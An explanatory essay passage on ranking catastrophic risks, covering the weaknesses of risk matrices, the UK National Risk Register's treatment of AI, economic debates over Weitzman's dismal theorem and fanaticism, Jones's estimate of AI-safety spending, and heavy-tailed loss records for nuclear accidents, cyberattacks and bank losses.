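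Matrices do worst when frequency and severity are negatively correlated, so that the more severe risks are also the rarer ones. Cox's counterexample, as Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) describe it in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, uses the two-by-two matrix above and assumes that frequency = z − severity. With z at 0.75, some of the risks on that line are:

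| Frequency | Severity | Frequency × severity | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.065 | Medium |
| 0.55 | 0.20 | 0.110 | Medium |
| 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.141 | Low |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.135 | Low |
| 0.15 | 0.60 | 0.090 | Medium |
| 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 | Medium |

Every low-rated risk on the line has an expected loss of at least 0.125, and every medium-rated risk has less. An organisation that used the matrix to choose between a medium-rated and a low-rated risk would therefore always prioritise the one with the smaller expected loss. Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" in such cases, because tossing a coin would give the right answer half the time.

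Real risks don't lie on a straight line, so this shows what can happen rather than what usually happens. But the negative correlation is probably common. Vatanpour and colleagues expect it in many, if not most, settings where people use matrices, because risk management has already made the most serious hazards less frequent.

#### Whether better colours would help

Choosing ratings more carefully prevents some errors. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, which explains Cox's proofs step by step, starts with the modest requirement that every risk in the top category be larger than every risk in the bottom one. Risks with the same expected loss lie on a downward-sloping curve, while the edges of the cells are horizontal or vertical. If a top-rated cell shared an edge with a bottom-rated cell, one of these curves would pass through both,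 and some risks in the bottom-rated cell would be larger than some in the top-rated one. Top-rated and bottom-rated cells therefore can't share an edge.

Cox adds two requirements. A risk that grows in both likelihood and severity should pass through a middle category between the bottom and the top, and risks of equal size should get the same rating, at least in the top and bottom categories. With three ratings, there is only one way to rate the cells of a three-by-three matrix that meets all of these requirements. Every cell in the lowest likelihood band or the lowest severity band gets the bottom rating, the cell where both are highest gets the top rating, and the remaining three get the middle one.

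This is a problem when assessing catastrophic risks, because a risk in the lowest likelihood band gets the bottom rating however severe it is. If the likelihood and severity scales run from 0 to 1 and are split into thirds, a 30% chance of the worst possible outcome rates below a 35% chance of an outcome 35% as bad, even though the first has an expected loss of 0.30 and the second about 0.12.

### Why heavy tails make the errors worse

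Larger events are rarer for almost any hazard, so frequency and severity are negatively correlated even when tails are thin. But misrating the largest events matters little when the tail is thin, because they add little to the expected loss, whereas in a heavy tail they can account for most of it.

The five invented risks with equal expected deaths happen to lie on a power law with α at 1, since each fivefold rise in deaths makes an event of at least that size five times rarer. Suppose they are five versions of one hazard and α is really 0.9. Chance times deaths then rises steadily from 2.5 for the smallest version to 4.8 for the largest. All five stay in the same cells, so the products of their scores don't change, and the largest version still ranks joint last even though it has the most expected deaths.

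Another problem is that the top severity band has no upper limit. On the register's scale, a 0.1% chance of 2,000 deaths and a 0.1% chance of 20 million deaths belong in the same cell, although the expected tolls are 2 and 20,000. If deaths per event follow a power law that starts at one death and has an α of 1.1, half of all expected deaths come from events in this top band. Capping deaths per event at the world's population, about 8 billion, lowers the share only to 44%. The matrix therefore has only one band for events that cause roughly half of expected deaths, while the other four bands cover the rest.

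The cell that combines the lowest likelihood with the highest severity has to get a middle rating, which gives almost no information about the size of the risk. Severity has no upper limit, so the cell includes risks larger than any given top-rated one, and the bottom rating would be wrong. The top rating would also be wrong, because likelihood can be arbitrarily close to zero and the cell therefore includes very small risks too.

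### The blood-transfusion test

Vatanpour and colleagues looked for Cox's problem in real data. They took 12 infections that can pass through donated blood and used Canadian reports for 1987 to 1996 to estimate how common each was, nearly always among donors. They scored severity from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV and Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, using criteria from Britain's National Health Service. They then placed the infections on a matrix with logarithmic bands and compared each infection's colour with its frequency multiplied by its severity.

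The more severe infections tended to be rarer, with a rank correlation of −0.81, so the data met Cox's condition. The matrix still put the categories in the right order. Epstein-Barr virus, rated medium, had a risk value of 90, while no infection rated low had a value above 3. There was range compression, though, as the low category covered values from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold range.

The researchers found a reversal only after fitting a curve to the 12 infections and using it to create four hypothetical ones in a gap in the data. Two of these fell in medium cells, with risk values of 0.21 and 0.50. TT virus was rated low even though its risk value was higher, at 3 in the original data and 10 on the fitted curve.

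The study confirms that reversals are possible with plausible numbers, but it found none among the real infections. The test was also lenient because its severity values came from the severity categories, so it could not detect errors caused by differences within a category.

The reversal seems to come from the colours rather than the bands. TT virus was in the highest of six frequency bands and the lowest of five severity bands, so its band numbers add up to 7, while those of each imaginary infection add up to 6. If the colours had followed these totals, TT virus could not have been rated lower than either infection.

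### How far the defence of matrices succeeds

Vatanpour and colleagues report that Levine, another critic of matrices, proposed logarithmic scales to remedy range compression. These scales also limit the size of ranking errors if risks are rated by the sum of their two scores. Suppose every band covers a factor of five, so each cell covers a factor of 25 in expected loss. If two risks' totals differ by two or more, the risk with the higher total always has the larger expected loss. If they differ by one, the order can be wrong, but the lower-rated risk's expected loss is at most five times the other's.

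That is probably good enough for screening everyday harms. An organisation with 200 risks can use such a matrix to decide which 20 deserve a proper estimate. But the guarantee requires every band to have an upper limit and a lower limit above zero. The register's top severity band has no upper limit and its bottom likelihood band has no lower limit above zero, so a total gives very little information about a risk in both bands. An unprecedented catastrophe can easily fall in both. About ten more severity bands would extend the scale from 1,000 deaths to the world's population, but someone would still have to estimate the likelihood of events in each band.

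Matrices also help people talk about risk. The ISO guidance that Vatanpour and colleagues quote lists ease of use and rapid ranking as strengths, although it warns that different raters often disagree and that nobody can say how many low risks equal a medium one. Vatanpour and colleagues would keep matrices because building one can start a useful discussion among staff about what might go wrong. They want the results to inform decisions without determining them. This part of the defence is convincing, partly because it depends so little on the ratings being accurate.

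Talbot (2018) accepts that matrices have many limitations and says that they can produce misleading ratings when the people using them are inexperienced, biased or pursuing an agenda. That is surely true, but it doesn't answer Cox's counterexample, in which the matrix reverses the order of the risks even though the analyst knows every frequency and severity exactly and has no agenda.

### Scenarios and AI in the National Risk Register

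A hazard such as flooding can cause anything from minor property damage to mass deaths, so the UK government has to choose one version of it to plot on a risk matrix. It uses the "reasonable worst-case scenario", which *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes.

This is sensible for planning, because a council can't stock supplies for every conceivable flood. But when used to rank risks by expected loss, it leaves out the part of a heavy tail that may matter most. For risk B in the earlier examples, with α at 1.1, planners who excluded the worst one in 2,000 events would leave out half of the expected loss. The choice of scenario also changes a hazard's position on the grid, since a more severe version is less likely.

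A reassessment can greatly change a risk's position in the matrix. The failure of water infrastructure had the lowest impact score in the 2025 edition but has the highest in the 2026 guide, after further analysis found much larger effects on essential services. It is now in the same cell as a pandemic in which up to half the population falls ill.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* reports that the new entry for a digital outage has a likelihood from 1% to over 25% and an impact from moderate to catastrophic. The guide's matrix plots this risk in a single cell, although if deaths determined the impact score, the expected deaths would range from 0.4 to more than 250.

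Two other features make risks harder to compare. The government assesses accidents and natural hazards over five years but malicious attacks over two, so a 10% chance means about 2% a year for a flood and 5% a year for a cyberattack. And for some sensitive risks, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* averages the scores of a whole group. If one scenario kills 5 people and another kills 3,125, the average toll is 1,565, but their impact scores of 1 and 5 average 3, which stands for 41 to 200 deaths.

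The register can still be a good planning document despite this. The Cabinet Office says the register does not aim to capture every risk, and that its scenarios are a basis for planning for consequences that many emergencies share. For example, hospitals need backup power whether a storm or a hacker cuts the supply.

The UK government published the latest edition, the *National Risk Register 2026*, on 14 July 2026. The register's guide classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, a long-term challenge that gradually erodes the economy, security or way of life. The matrix covers acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response. The government assesses chronic risks by a separate method because, as it explained in the 2025 edition, their systemic and enduring nature makes "traditional probabilistic impact assessments" less effective. AI still affects the matrix indirectly,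 because departments must show how chronic risks worsen acute ones. The guide's example is AI that makes cyberattacks faster and easier to launch.

In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition of the register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the minister Dan Jarvis (2026) replied that the 2025 register already referred to AI as a chronic risk. That category suits gradual harms such as misinformation, but a sudden loss of control would call for an emergency response, which is the government's test for an acute risk. Leaving AI off the risk matrix avoids a rating that would be very hard to defend, but it also prevents planners from using the register to compare AI with flooding.

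## Economic and philosophical arguments about extreme losses

Averages of past losses usually miss the largest events, and a risk matrix does not show how large those events are. Economists and philosophers have asked what a decision-maker should do after fully accounting for them. The economists' debate is about climate change, but their arguments apply to any harm with few data and no obvious upper limit. Martin Weitzman, who began the debate, listed "runaway computer systems" among the dangers that might be comparable to climate change.

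### Weitzman's dismal theorem

An extra $100 matters much more to someone living on $500 a year than to someone living on $50,000. Economists often model this with constant relative risk aversion, in which the value of one more unit of consumption (its marginal utility) is C^−η, where C is consumption and η measures risk aversion. When η is 2, halving a person's consumption makes an extra dollar four times as valuable to them.

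Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, asks how much consumption society should give up now to have one more unit for certain in about two centuries. He sets present consumption at 1, lets C be future consumption after climate damage, and writes Y for ln C. The amount is

E[M] = β × E[C^−η] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β is a discount for the delay. He uses E[M] as a general indicator of what protection against a bad future is worth.

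If Y is normally distributed with known mean μ and standard deviation s, the probability of a terrible future falls fast enough with its severity that E[M] is finite and equals β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2).

Nobody knows s, which determines how bad the bad futures can be. An analyst has to infer it from n observations, which Weitzman compares to the findings of n studies, and from prior beliefs, whose strength he calls k. Each possible value of s gives a different normal distribution. Averaging over them gives a Student-t distribution, which has a power-law tail because the average includes some chance that s is very large. With ten degrees of freedom, the chance of an outcome more than six estimated standard deviations below the mean is about 1 in 15,000, compared with 1 in a billion if the analyst knew s.

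The tail now falls as a power of the distance from the mean, while marginal utility rises exponentially. With η = 2, μ = 0, ten degrees of freedom and an estimated spread of 0.1, the probability density drops by about two-thirds between Y = −10 and Y = −11, but an extra unit of consumption becomes 7.4 times as valuable. The product of density and marginal utility therefore grows about 2.6 times. It keeps growing as Y falls further, which makes E[M] infinite. More observations make the tail thinner, but for any finite n it still follows a power law, so marginal utility eventually rises faster than the density falls.

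At Y = −10, someone who now lives on $50,000 a year would be living on about $2. Nobody could survive on that, so Weitzman adds a minimum level of consumption, D, below which people die. He derives D from the value of a statistical life, the rate at which people trade money for small changes in their risk of death. He calls the equivalent value for a whole society λ and measures it in years of consumption. When η is 2, D = 1/(1 + λ). A λ of 100, roughly in line with studies of individual lives, puts D at 1% of present consumption. The end of civilisation presumably calls for a much higher λ, and a λ of 1,000 puts D at 0.1%.

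The dismal theorem is the result that E[M] grows without limit as λ grows, whatever the values of n and k. Weitzman's utility function also gives the share of consumption, w, that society would give up to remove a probability q of the fatal outcome. When η is 2,

w = qλ/(1 + qλ)

In Weitzman's own example, q is 0.5% and λ is 1,000, so society would give up 83% of its consumption. With the same probability, a λ of 100 gives 33% and a λ of 10,000 gives 98%. All three answers are finite, but they imply very different policies, and λ is the number analysts know least about.

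### Nordhaus's objections

*Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (Nordhaus, 2010) distinguishes two ways extreme events can matter. Suppose a building code keeps houses 100 metres from a fault line because of the worst earthquake expected in a century. Planners then consider the thousand-year earthquake, the ten-thousand-year earthquake and so on. Under weak tail dominance, the safe distance grows but settles at some value. Under strong tail dominance, it grows without limit, so there is no best policy. The dismal theorem describes the second case, and Nordhaus thinks the theorem requires very strong assumptions.

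Nordhaus objects to the assumption that the harm of losing all consumption is infinite. He imagines an asteroid that society could deflect for $10 trillion. If society has constant relative risk aversion with a coefficient η above 1, it should pay even if the probability of impact were 10^−1,000,000. Real societies accept tiny risks of disaster when prevention is ruinously expensive, so he would treat near-zero consumption as extremely bad but not infinitely bad.

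He also shows that a heavy tail isn't enough to produce the result. If the probability density of very low consumption behaves like C^k (a different k from Weitzman's), expected marginal utility is infinite only when η is at least k + 1. To test whether real disasters meet this condition, he examined falls in output per person over ten-year periods in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. For falls of at least 15%, he estimated an exponent of 4.22. Using a rounder figure of 3, he concluded that η would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

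The margin is probably smaller than that. Nordhaus states his condition for the exponent of the density, but his estimates appear to be tail indices, which are one higher than that exponent, so an η of 3 would be enough. For falls of more than 70%, his estimate is only 2.36, with a standard error of 0.75 that he says is too low because the periods overlap. Weitzman's η of 2 is well within that range of error. These falls were also national disasters. A collapsing country can still receive food and money from abroad, but a global catastrophe would leave nobody outside it to help.

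Another objection, more important for ranking, is that the theorem includes no policies, so an infinite expected loss doesn't show that any particular safeguard is worth an infinite amount. If no available measure could stop the worst asteroids, they would not affect which measure to choose, however much they added to the expected loss.

### Pindyck's cap and Weitzman's reply

Pindyck (2010), in *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, accepts that the distribution may be heavy-tailed and changes the utility function instead. He argues that marginal utility should become very large, but not infinite, as consumption approaches zero.

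His example has two distributions for warming by the end of the century, an exponential with a mean of 2°C and a power law with a mean of 3°C. Both give roughly a 10% chance of at least 4.5°C. Warming of T degrees reduces consumption to 1/(1 + T) of its normal level, so 10°C destroys 91% of it. When η is 2, expected marginal utility is 13 under the exponential and infinite under the power law. Pindyck then stops marginal utility from rising beyond some temperature. His formulas give these results for several choices of that temperature:

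| Temperature at which marginal utility stops rising | Consumption left | Expected marginal utility, exponential | Expected marginal utility, power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5°C | 17% | 10.4 | 7.9 |
| 10°C | 9% | 12.6 | 12.8 |
| 20°C | 5% | 13.0 | 20.8 |
| 100°C | 1% | 13.0 | 63.1 |
| No limit | – | 13 | infinite |

With the limit at 5°C, the case for protection is stronger under the thin tail than under the heavy one. The thin tail gives a higher chance of moderately bad outcomes, such as warming of more than 3°C, and the limit removes much of the extra weight that the heavy tail puts on extreme outcomes. Pindyck is therefore right that a heavy tail does not automatically justify more spending.

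*Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (Weitzman, 2009), a reply to an earlier version of Nordhaus's objections, concedes that the infinity is easy to remove. An analyst can change the utility function, cut off the tail or put a value on survival. But the result then depends on details of the change that nobody has good grounds for choosing. In Pindyck's example, moving the limit from 5°C to 100°C raises the exponential result by a quarter but multiplies the power-law result by eight. The same problem arose earlier with caps on money losses, and risk aversion makes it worse because it gives extra weight to the largest losses.

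The damage formula matters as well. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, notes that a widely used formula puts the loss from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. After two centuries of 2% annual growth, that loss would leave people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, equivalent to growth of 1.9% a year. With damages that mild, extreme warming hardly affects the analysis, even when the temperature distribution has a heavy tail. The formula's designers meant it for small temperature changes, so applying it to 10°C means extrapolating far beyond its data.

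*Testing the Dismal Theorem* (Anthoff and Tol, 2021) tried to settle part of the dispute by estimating the tail index of the social cost of carbon, the damage done by one extra tonne of emissions. Two of three common climate-economy models did not support the theorem. The third supported it at low discount rates with most estimators, and previously published estimates gave it qualified support. These results are useful evidence about the models, but a model with a mild damage formula may produce a thin tail even if the real tail is heavy.

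Weitzman wants economists to keep using cost-benefit analysis, but to report how much their results depend on assumptions about extremes, and to study those extremes instead of refining the middle of the distribution. He would judge case by case how much the theorem matters, based on how much people know from data (n) and from prior understanding (k). Astronomers know a good deal about asteroid orbits and past impacts, so n is high. For genetically modified crops, he thinks natural selection gives some reason to doubt that artificial genes would spread disastrously in the wild, so k is fairly high. Catastrophic AI risk has no past cases and no agreed theory that limits the damage, so by this test it is closer to climate change than to asteroids or modified crops.

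### Fanaticism

The formula for w depends on probability only through its product with λ, so society should give up 99.9% of its consumption to remove a one-in-a-thousand risk if λ is a million, and the same share to remove a one-in-a-million risk if λ is a billion. Ranking by expected loss also multiplies probability by severity, so a harm, however unlikely, outranks any ordinary harm if it is severe enough, a property philosophers call fanaticism.

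A regulator might compare a harm that will certainly kill 1,000 people with a one-in-a-trillion chance of human extinction. If only the 8 billion people now alive count, the expected loss from extinction is 0.008 lives, far below that of the certain harm. If the regulator also counts 10^16 people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected loss is 10,000 lives and extinction ranks first. The ranking then depends on a probability that no evidence could distinguish from one a thousand times smaller.

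It is hard to say where the reasoning goes wrong, although the obvious response is to reject any rule that allows this. Consider a sequence of risks that starts with a certain loss of 1,000 lives. Each step makes the loss ten times as large and reduces its probability by 1% of the previous value. Every step seems to make the risk worse, since a tenfold increase in deaths surely outweighs such a small drop in probability. If every step does make it worse, the risk after 3,000 steps must be worse than the certain loss of 1,000 lives, even though its probability is about one in 12 trillion.

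Hayden Wilkinson (2022) accepts the corresponding conclusion for gains in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. He argues that someone who rejects it must either refuse such trade-offs at some point, however much is at stake, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

He adds an argument from uncertainty about the rest of the world. Suppose a decision-maker cares about the total value of everything that ever happens, much of which no present choice can affect. If that background value is uncertain enough, the long shot can give a better chance than the safe option of reaching any given level of total value. Someone who rejects fanaticism may therefore have to base their choice partly on their beliefs about life in an ancient civilisation, which seem irrelevant. This argument is less of a problem for insurers and regulators, who usually care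 only about losses that a decision could change.

In *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2024), Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show that every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. Under a reckless theory, any certain benefit is worth giving up for a tiny chance of a sufficiently large one. Under a timid theory, it is sometimes worth passing up an arbitrarily large possible gain to avoid a tiny increase in risk. Under a non-transitive theory, each option in a sequence can be better than the one before it without the last being better than the first.

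The non-transitive option is the least attractive for ranking harms because it may not produce a ranked list. Expected loss is reckless if losses have no upper limit. If severity is limited, expected loss becomes timid near the limit, where harms can hardly get worse and even a small drop in probability outweighs any further increase in severity. That timidity seems tolerable when the limit has a physical basis, such as the number of people alive, but it is harder to defend when an analyst chooses the limit only to avoid an unwelcome ranking.

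### Ignoring tiny probabilities

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Bradley Monton (2019) proposes a simpler solution, that people should treat probabilities below some threshold as zero and maximise expected utility with the rest. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century, when the naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. Monton's threshold is about one in two quadrillion, and he allows that others may reasonably choose different ones.

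In her doctoral thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (2022), Petra Kosonen raises several objections to ignoring outcomes whose probability falls below a threshold. One is that the result can depend on how finely someone divides the possible outcomes. Suppose the threshold is one in a million and an AI system has a one-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster. An analyst who lists the disaster as one outcome has to count it. An analyst who divides it into 1,000 separate pathways, each with a one-in-10-million chance, ignores them all, so the more detailed description makes the same system look safer.

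Grouping the pathways avoids this but requires a rule for which ones belong together. Kosonen also considers versions that apply the threshold to the tail of the distribution as a whole, so that an analyst ignores only the most extreme outcomes, whose combined probability is tiny. These versions handle the example better because the pathways' combined probability exceeds the threshold.

Her *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* (2024) presents a further problem. People who ignore small probabilities can be led into a series of trades that leaves them worse off, because their preferences change as events unfold. Suppose a fault has a one-in-1,000 chance of occurring, and after a fault there is a one-in-10,000 chance of catastrophe unless a safeguard is in place. The overall chance of catastrophe without the safeguard is one in 10 million. An owner who ignores probabilities below one in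 a million would sell the safeguard for a dollar. If the fault then occurs, the chance of catastrophe rises to one in 10,000, and the owner would pay a great deal to get the safeguard back, despite having known from the start that this might happen.

Most published estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe are far above all of these thresholds. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), even the relatively sceptical superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) gave a median probability of 0.38% that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. That is 38 times Buffon's threshold and trillions of times Monton's. With 8 billion people now alive, it implies about 30 million expected deaths, not counting future generations. Someone can reject the estimate as unreliable, but the expected loss isn't large only because a tiny probability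 is multiplied by astronomical stakes.

The problem can still arise when an organisation evaluates a single safeguard. A software patch might lower the chance of catastrophe by one in a billion, and an organisation whose threshold excludes such small changes would reject it. The organisation would also reject each of a million similar patches, although together they might lower the chance by as much as one in 1,000. To avoid this, it would have to apply the threshold to the whole programme of safeguards.

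### Jones's calculation for AI

The economist Charles Jones avoids both infinite losses and tiny probabilities in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025). He begins with the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Many experts think AI poses at least as large a risk over the next decade.

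A second estimate, based on the value of a statistical life, gives a similar answer. If a life is worth $10 million, a person should be willing to pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death, which is more than the US GDP per person of about $86,000. If the danger is spread over the next 10 to 20 years, this suggests spending about 5% to 10% of income each year.

That calculation gives the value of removing the whole risk, which no budget is likely to do. In Jones's model, spending lowers the probability of catastrophe with diminishing returns, and some risk may remain however much society spends. Society should therefore increase spending until the last dollar saves only a dollar's worth of expected life. For most of the parameter values he tries, optimal spending is at least 1% of GDP a year, even when future generations are given no weight.

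A simplified version with invented figures makes it easier to see what the answer depends on. Let V be the value of a life, p the risk over the next decade and x the total spending per person. Suppose half the risk cannot be removed, and every h dollars spent per person halves what is left of the other half. The best x is the one that minimises

x + V × p × [½ + ½ × 2^(−x/h)]

With V at $10 million, the best annual spending as a share of GDP per person is:

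| Cost per person of halving the removable risk (h) | Risk of 0.1% | Risk of 1% | Risk of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| $10,000 | 0 | 2.1% | 5.9% |
| $40,000 | 0 | 0 | 14.5% |

A hundredfold increase in the risk raises spending only fivefold when safeguards are cheap, but from nothing to 14.5% when they are expensive. Lower effectiveness can also raise or lower spending. At a risk of 10%, more expensive safeguards call for a larger budget, but at 1% they eventually stop being worth buying. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is therefore not enough to set the budget, and there is even less evidence about how much a given sum would reduce the risk.

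Jones's answer stays finite because he counts only people now alive and puts a limited money value on each life. Some evidence for that value comes from how people respond to small risks, such as workers demanding extra pay for dangerous jobs. Whether the value applies to a risk that everyone would die together is less certain, since people may care about humanity's survival as well as their own. Adding a value for future generations would raise the recommended spending but also bring back Weitzman's problem, because nobody has comparable evidence of what that value should be.

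## What records of past losses show

How much society should spend on protection depends partly on how likely the worst losses are, and some hazards have records long enough to help estimate that. Researchers have estimated the tail index α for disasters, bank losses, cyberattacks and wars, and many of their estimates are below 1, where a power law without a cap has an infinite mean. Catastrophic AI harm has no record of its own, so an analyst has to borrow estimates from these hazards or extrapolate from small AI incidents.

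### Measured tail indices

The published indices describe different quantities, because researchers can count only what somebody has recorded. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2015), in *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, calculated the cost of 174 nuclear accidents by adding up property damage, evacuation, clean-up, lost output and legal claims, plus $6 million for each death. Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, counted the personal records lost in 956 data thefts and leaks. *Black swans or dragon kings?* (2011) used the insurance market's catastrophe losses from 1990 to 2004. Moscadelli, in *The modelling of operational risk*, studied banks' operational losses, which come from fraud, errors and failed systems rather than bad loans or investments.

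| Harm | What the researchers counted | α | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | Losses | 0.6–1.5 | Chen and Wang |
| Earthquakes | Deaths, in events with at least 20,000 | 0.90 | Clark |
| Windstorms | Losses | about 0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Wildfires in Alberta | Cost of fighting them | about 0.85 | Chen and Wang |
| Insured catastrophes | Market losses | about 0.97 | *Black swans or dragon kings?* |
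| Nuclear accidents since 1980 | Total cost, above $20 million | 0.5–0.6 | Wheatley and colleagues |
| Bank operational losses | Losses in eight business lines | 0.7–1.2 | Moscadelli, as reported by Chen and Wang |
| Data thefts and leaks | Personal records, above about 70,000 | 0.7 | Maillart and Sornette |
| Cyber incidents | Losses | 0.6–0.7 | Chen and Wang |
| Wars | Deaths | about 0.53 | *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* |
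| Pandemics | Deaths | below 1 | Chen and Wang |

The table isn't a fair sample of all hazards, because Chen and Wang chose their examples to show that infinite-mean models occur in practice. They also mention lighter tails. For example, the default α for most kinds of major damage is between 1 and 2 in a standard document for Switzerland's solvency test for insurers.

Researchers usually obtain such figures in one of two ways. Some use the Hill estimator, and others choose a high threshold and fit a generalised Pareto distribution to the amounts by which losses exceed it:

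P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

Here β sets the scale, and α is 1/ξ when ξ is positive. As Chen and Wang explain, this is the only family of distributions that such excesses can approach as the threshold rises. It includes the exponential distribution, at ξ = 0, so the fitted distribution can also be thin-tailed. One common check on the fit, a plot of the average excess against the threshold, doesn't work when the mean is infinite.

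The evidence for an infinite-mean model is better for nuclear accidents than for most kinds of bank loss. Six of the eight tail indices estimated for bank losses are below 1, but only two are significantly below 1 at the 95% level. The nuclear estimate is based on only 59 accidents, but its standard error is about 0.07, which puts α between roughly 0.4 and 0.7.

### Power laws and their rivals

The exceedance curve of a power law is a straight line on a graph with logarithmic axes. Part of the curve is also nearly straight for a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve. The table compares a power law with α = 0.74 to a lognormal with the same chances of a loss above 10θ and above 100θ.

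| Loss greater than | Power law | Lognormal |
|---|---|---|
| 10θ | 1 in 5.5 | 1 in 5.5 |
| 100θ | 1 in 30 | 1 in 30 |
| 1,000θ | 1 in 170 | 1 in 350 |
| 10,000θ | 1 in 910 | 1 in 9,100 |
| 100,000θ | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 530,000 |

In a record of 150 losses, the power law predicts about 0.9 losses above 1,000θ and the lognormal about 0.4, so an analyst could not tell which curve was right by counting them. But the mean loss is about 23θ under the lognormal and infinite under the power law. A ranking by expected loss can therefore depend on which curve the analyst chooses, even though the data do not determine that choice.

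Maillart and Sornette tested their power law against a stretched exponential, whose tail falls faster than any power law's. The stretched exponential has an extra parameter and includes the power law as a limiting case, so it always fits at least as well. For events involving more than about 70,000 records, the extra parameter did not significantly improve the fit. The power law alone did not adequately fit smaller events, perhaps because small thefts go unreported. Others disagree about how heavy the cyber tail is. *Incident-Specific Cyber Insurance* (Chong, Linders and colleagues, 2023) cites work by Dacorogna and colleagues that finds a finite expected loss.

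The largest events can also be bigger than a power law predicts. Researchers call these events "dragon kings" and suspect that they have a different cause from smaller ones. Whether an event looks like a dragon king can depend on which data the curve is fitted to. *Black swans or dragon kings?* found that two of the three largest insured catastrophes looked like outliers when the curve was fitted to the whole data set, but none did when it was fitted only to the tail.

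The evidence from nuclear accidents is stronger. The 2011 Fukushima disaster, with an expected cost of $170 billion, accounts for nearly 60% of the damage from all 174 accidents in the record. *Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) calculates that a pure power law would need an α of 0.4 to match that share. It also finds outliers in the amounts of radiation released, and concludes that the largest accidents are dragon kings. This evidence is suggestive but depends on very few accidents. With an α of 0.55, the largest accident would account for about 45% of the total on average, and its share would vary a lot by chance.

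#### A tail that changed

A tail index estimated from past losses helps predict future losses only if the process that produces them stays the same. In *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems*, Sornette, Maillart and Kröger (2012) estimated a tail index (α) of about 0.7 from 99 nuclear events. They found that accidents became about 70% less frequent after Chernobyl, but the distribution of losses did not change significantly.

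Using more events, Wheatley and colleagues did find a change, shortly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979. The median cost of an accident above $20 million fell from $283 million to $77 million, but the tail, which had fallen off exponentially before 1980, became much heavier. Analysts working in 1979, before Chernobyl and Fukushima, would probably have concluded from the accidents recorded up to then that nuclear losses were thin-tailed. Wheatley and colleagues note that better control of a complex system often suppresses small failures but makes extreme ones more frequent or larger, and they say this may have happened here.

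But even an imperfect record can correct a model. Sornette and colleagues compared the 99 events with the nuclear industry's engineering models and found the models understated the frequency of losses above $1 billion by a factor of about 100.

### The banks' 1-in-1,000-year losses

Banks have already tried to set policy using modelled extremes. Basel II, the international agreement on bank capital published in 2004, required them to hold capital against operational losses. The most sophisticated of its three methods for calculating that capital let a bank use its own model. The bank estimated how often losses occurred and how large they were, combined the two into a distribution for the year's total, and took from it the 99.9% Value-at-Risk, the total it would exceed once in 1,000 years. Rachev, Chernobai and Menn give the general formula for the capital charge as the sum of 56 such figures,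 one for each pairing of eight business lines with seven types of event.

*The Modelling of Operational Risk* used a data set of more than 47,000 ordinary losses from 89 banks. In *Implications of Alternative Operational Risk Modeling Techniques*, de Fontnouvelle, Rosengren and Jordan also found that a Pareto-type distribution may describe losses well in most business lines and event types. But no bank had close to 1,000 years of data, so the capital figure came from extending the fitted curve.

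When losses follow a power law with a small α, a bank has an extreme year almost only when it suffers one extreme loss. If it has N losses a year above θ, its 99.9% Value-at-Risk is therefore roughly

θ × (N / 0.001)^(1/α)

For a business line with ten losses a year above $1 million, the formula gives these results:

| α | Loss exceeded once in 1,000 years |
|---|---|
| 1.2 | $2.2 billion |
| 1.1 | $4.3 billion |
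| 1.0 | $10 billion |
| 0.9 | $28 billion |
| 0.7 | $518 billion |

These values of α cover the range that Moscadelli found. The bottom figure is more than almost any bank is worth. *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* corrects for this by capping losses at the bank's entire value. The shadow mean uses a similar cap.

Adding the 56 figures together can also understate the bank's total risk when losses have an infinite mean. Regulators could regard the sum as cautious because it allows for every business line having its worst year at once. But if 56 independent lines all had the same power-law losses with α at 0.7, the bank's true 99.9% Value-at-Risk would be about 5.6 times the sum. Neslehová, Embrechts and Chavez-Demoulin (2006), in *Infinite Mean Models and the LDA for Operational Risk*, drew attention to such failures of diversification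 while banks were still building their models.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision proposed dropping the modelled approach in 2016 and replaced it with a standard formula in its final reforms of 2017. It objected to the models' complexity and said that the wide range of modelling practices made banks' capital figures hard to compare. Heavy tails probably made comparison much harder. Two competent teams could look at the same losses and choose an α of 0.9 or 1.1, and in the example above that choice changes the capital required by a factor of more than six. The new formula starts from a bank's income. For larger banks, it also adjusts for average losses over ten years, unless the national regulator opts out. The formula is easier to check, but a ten-year average will usually miss the largest losses.

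### Inferring large cyberattacks from small ones

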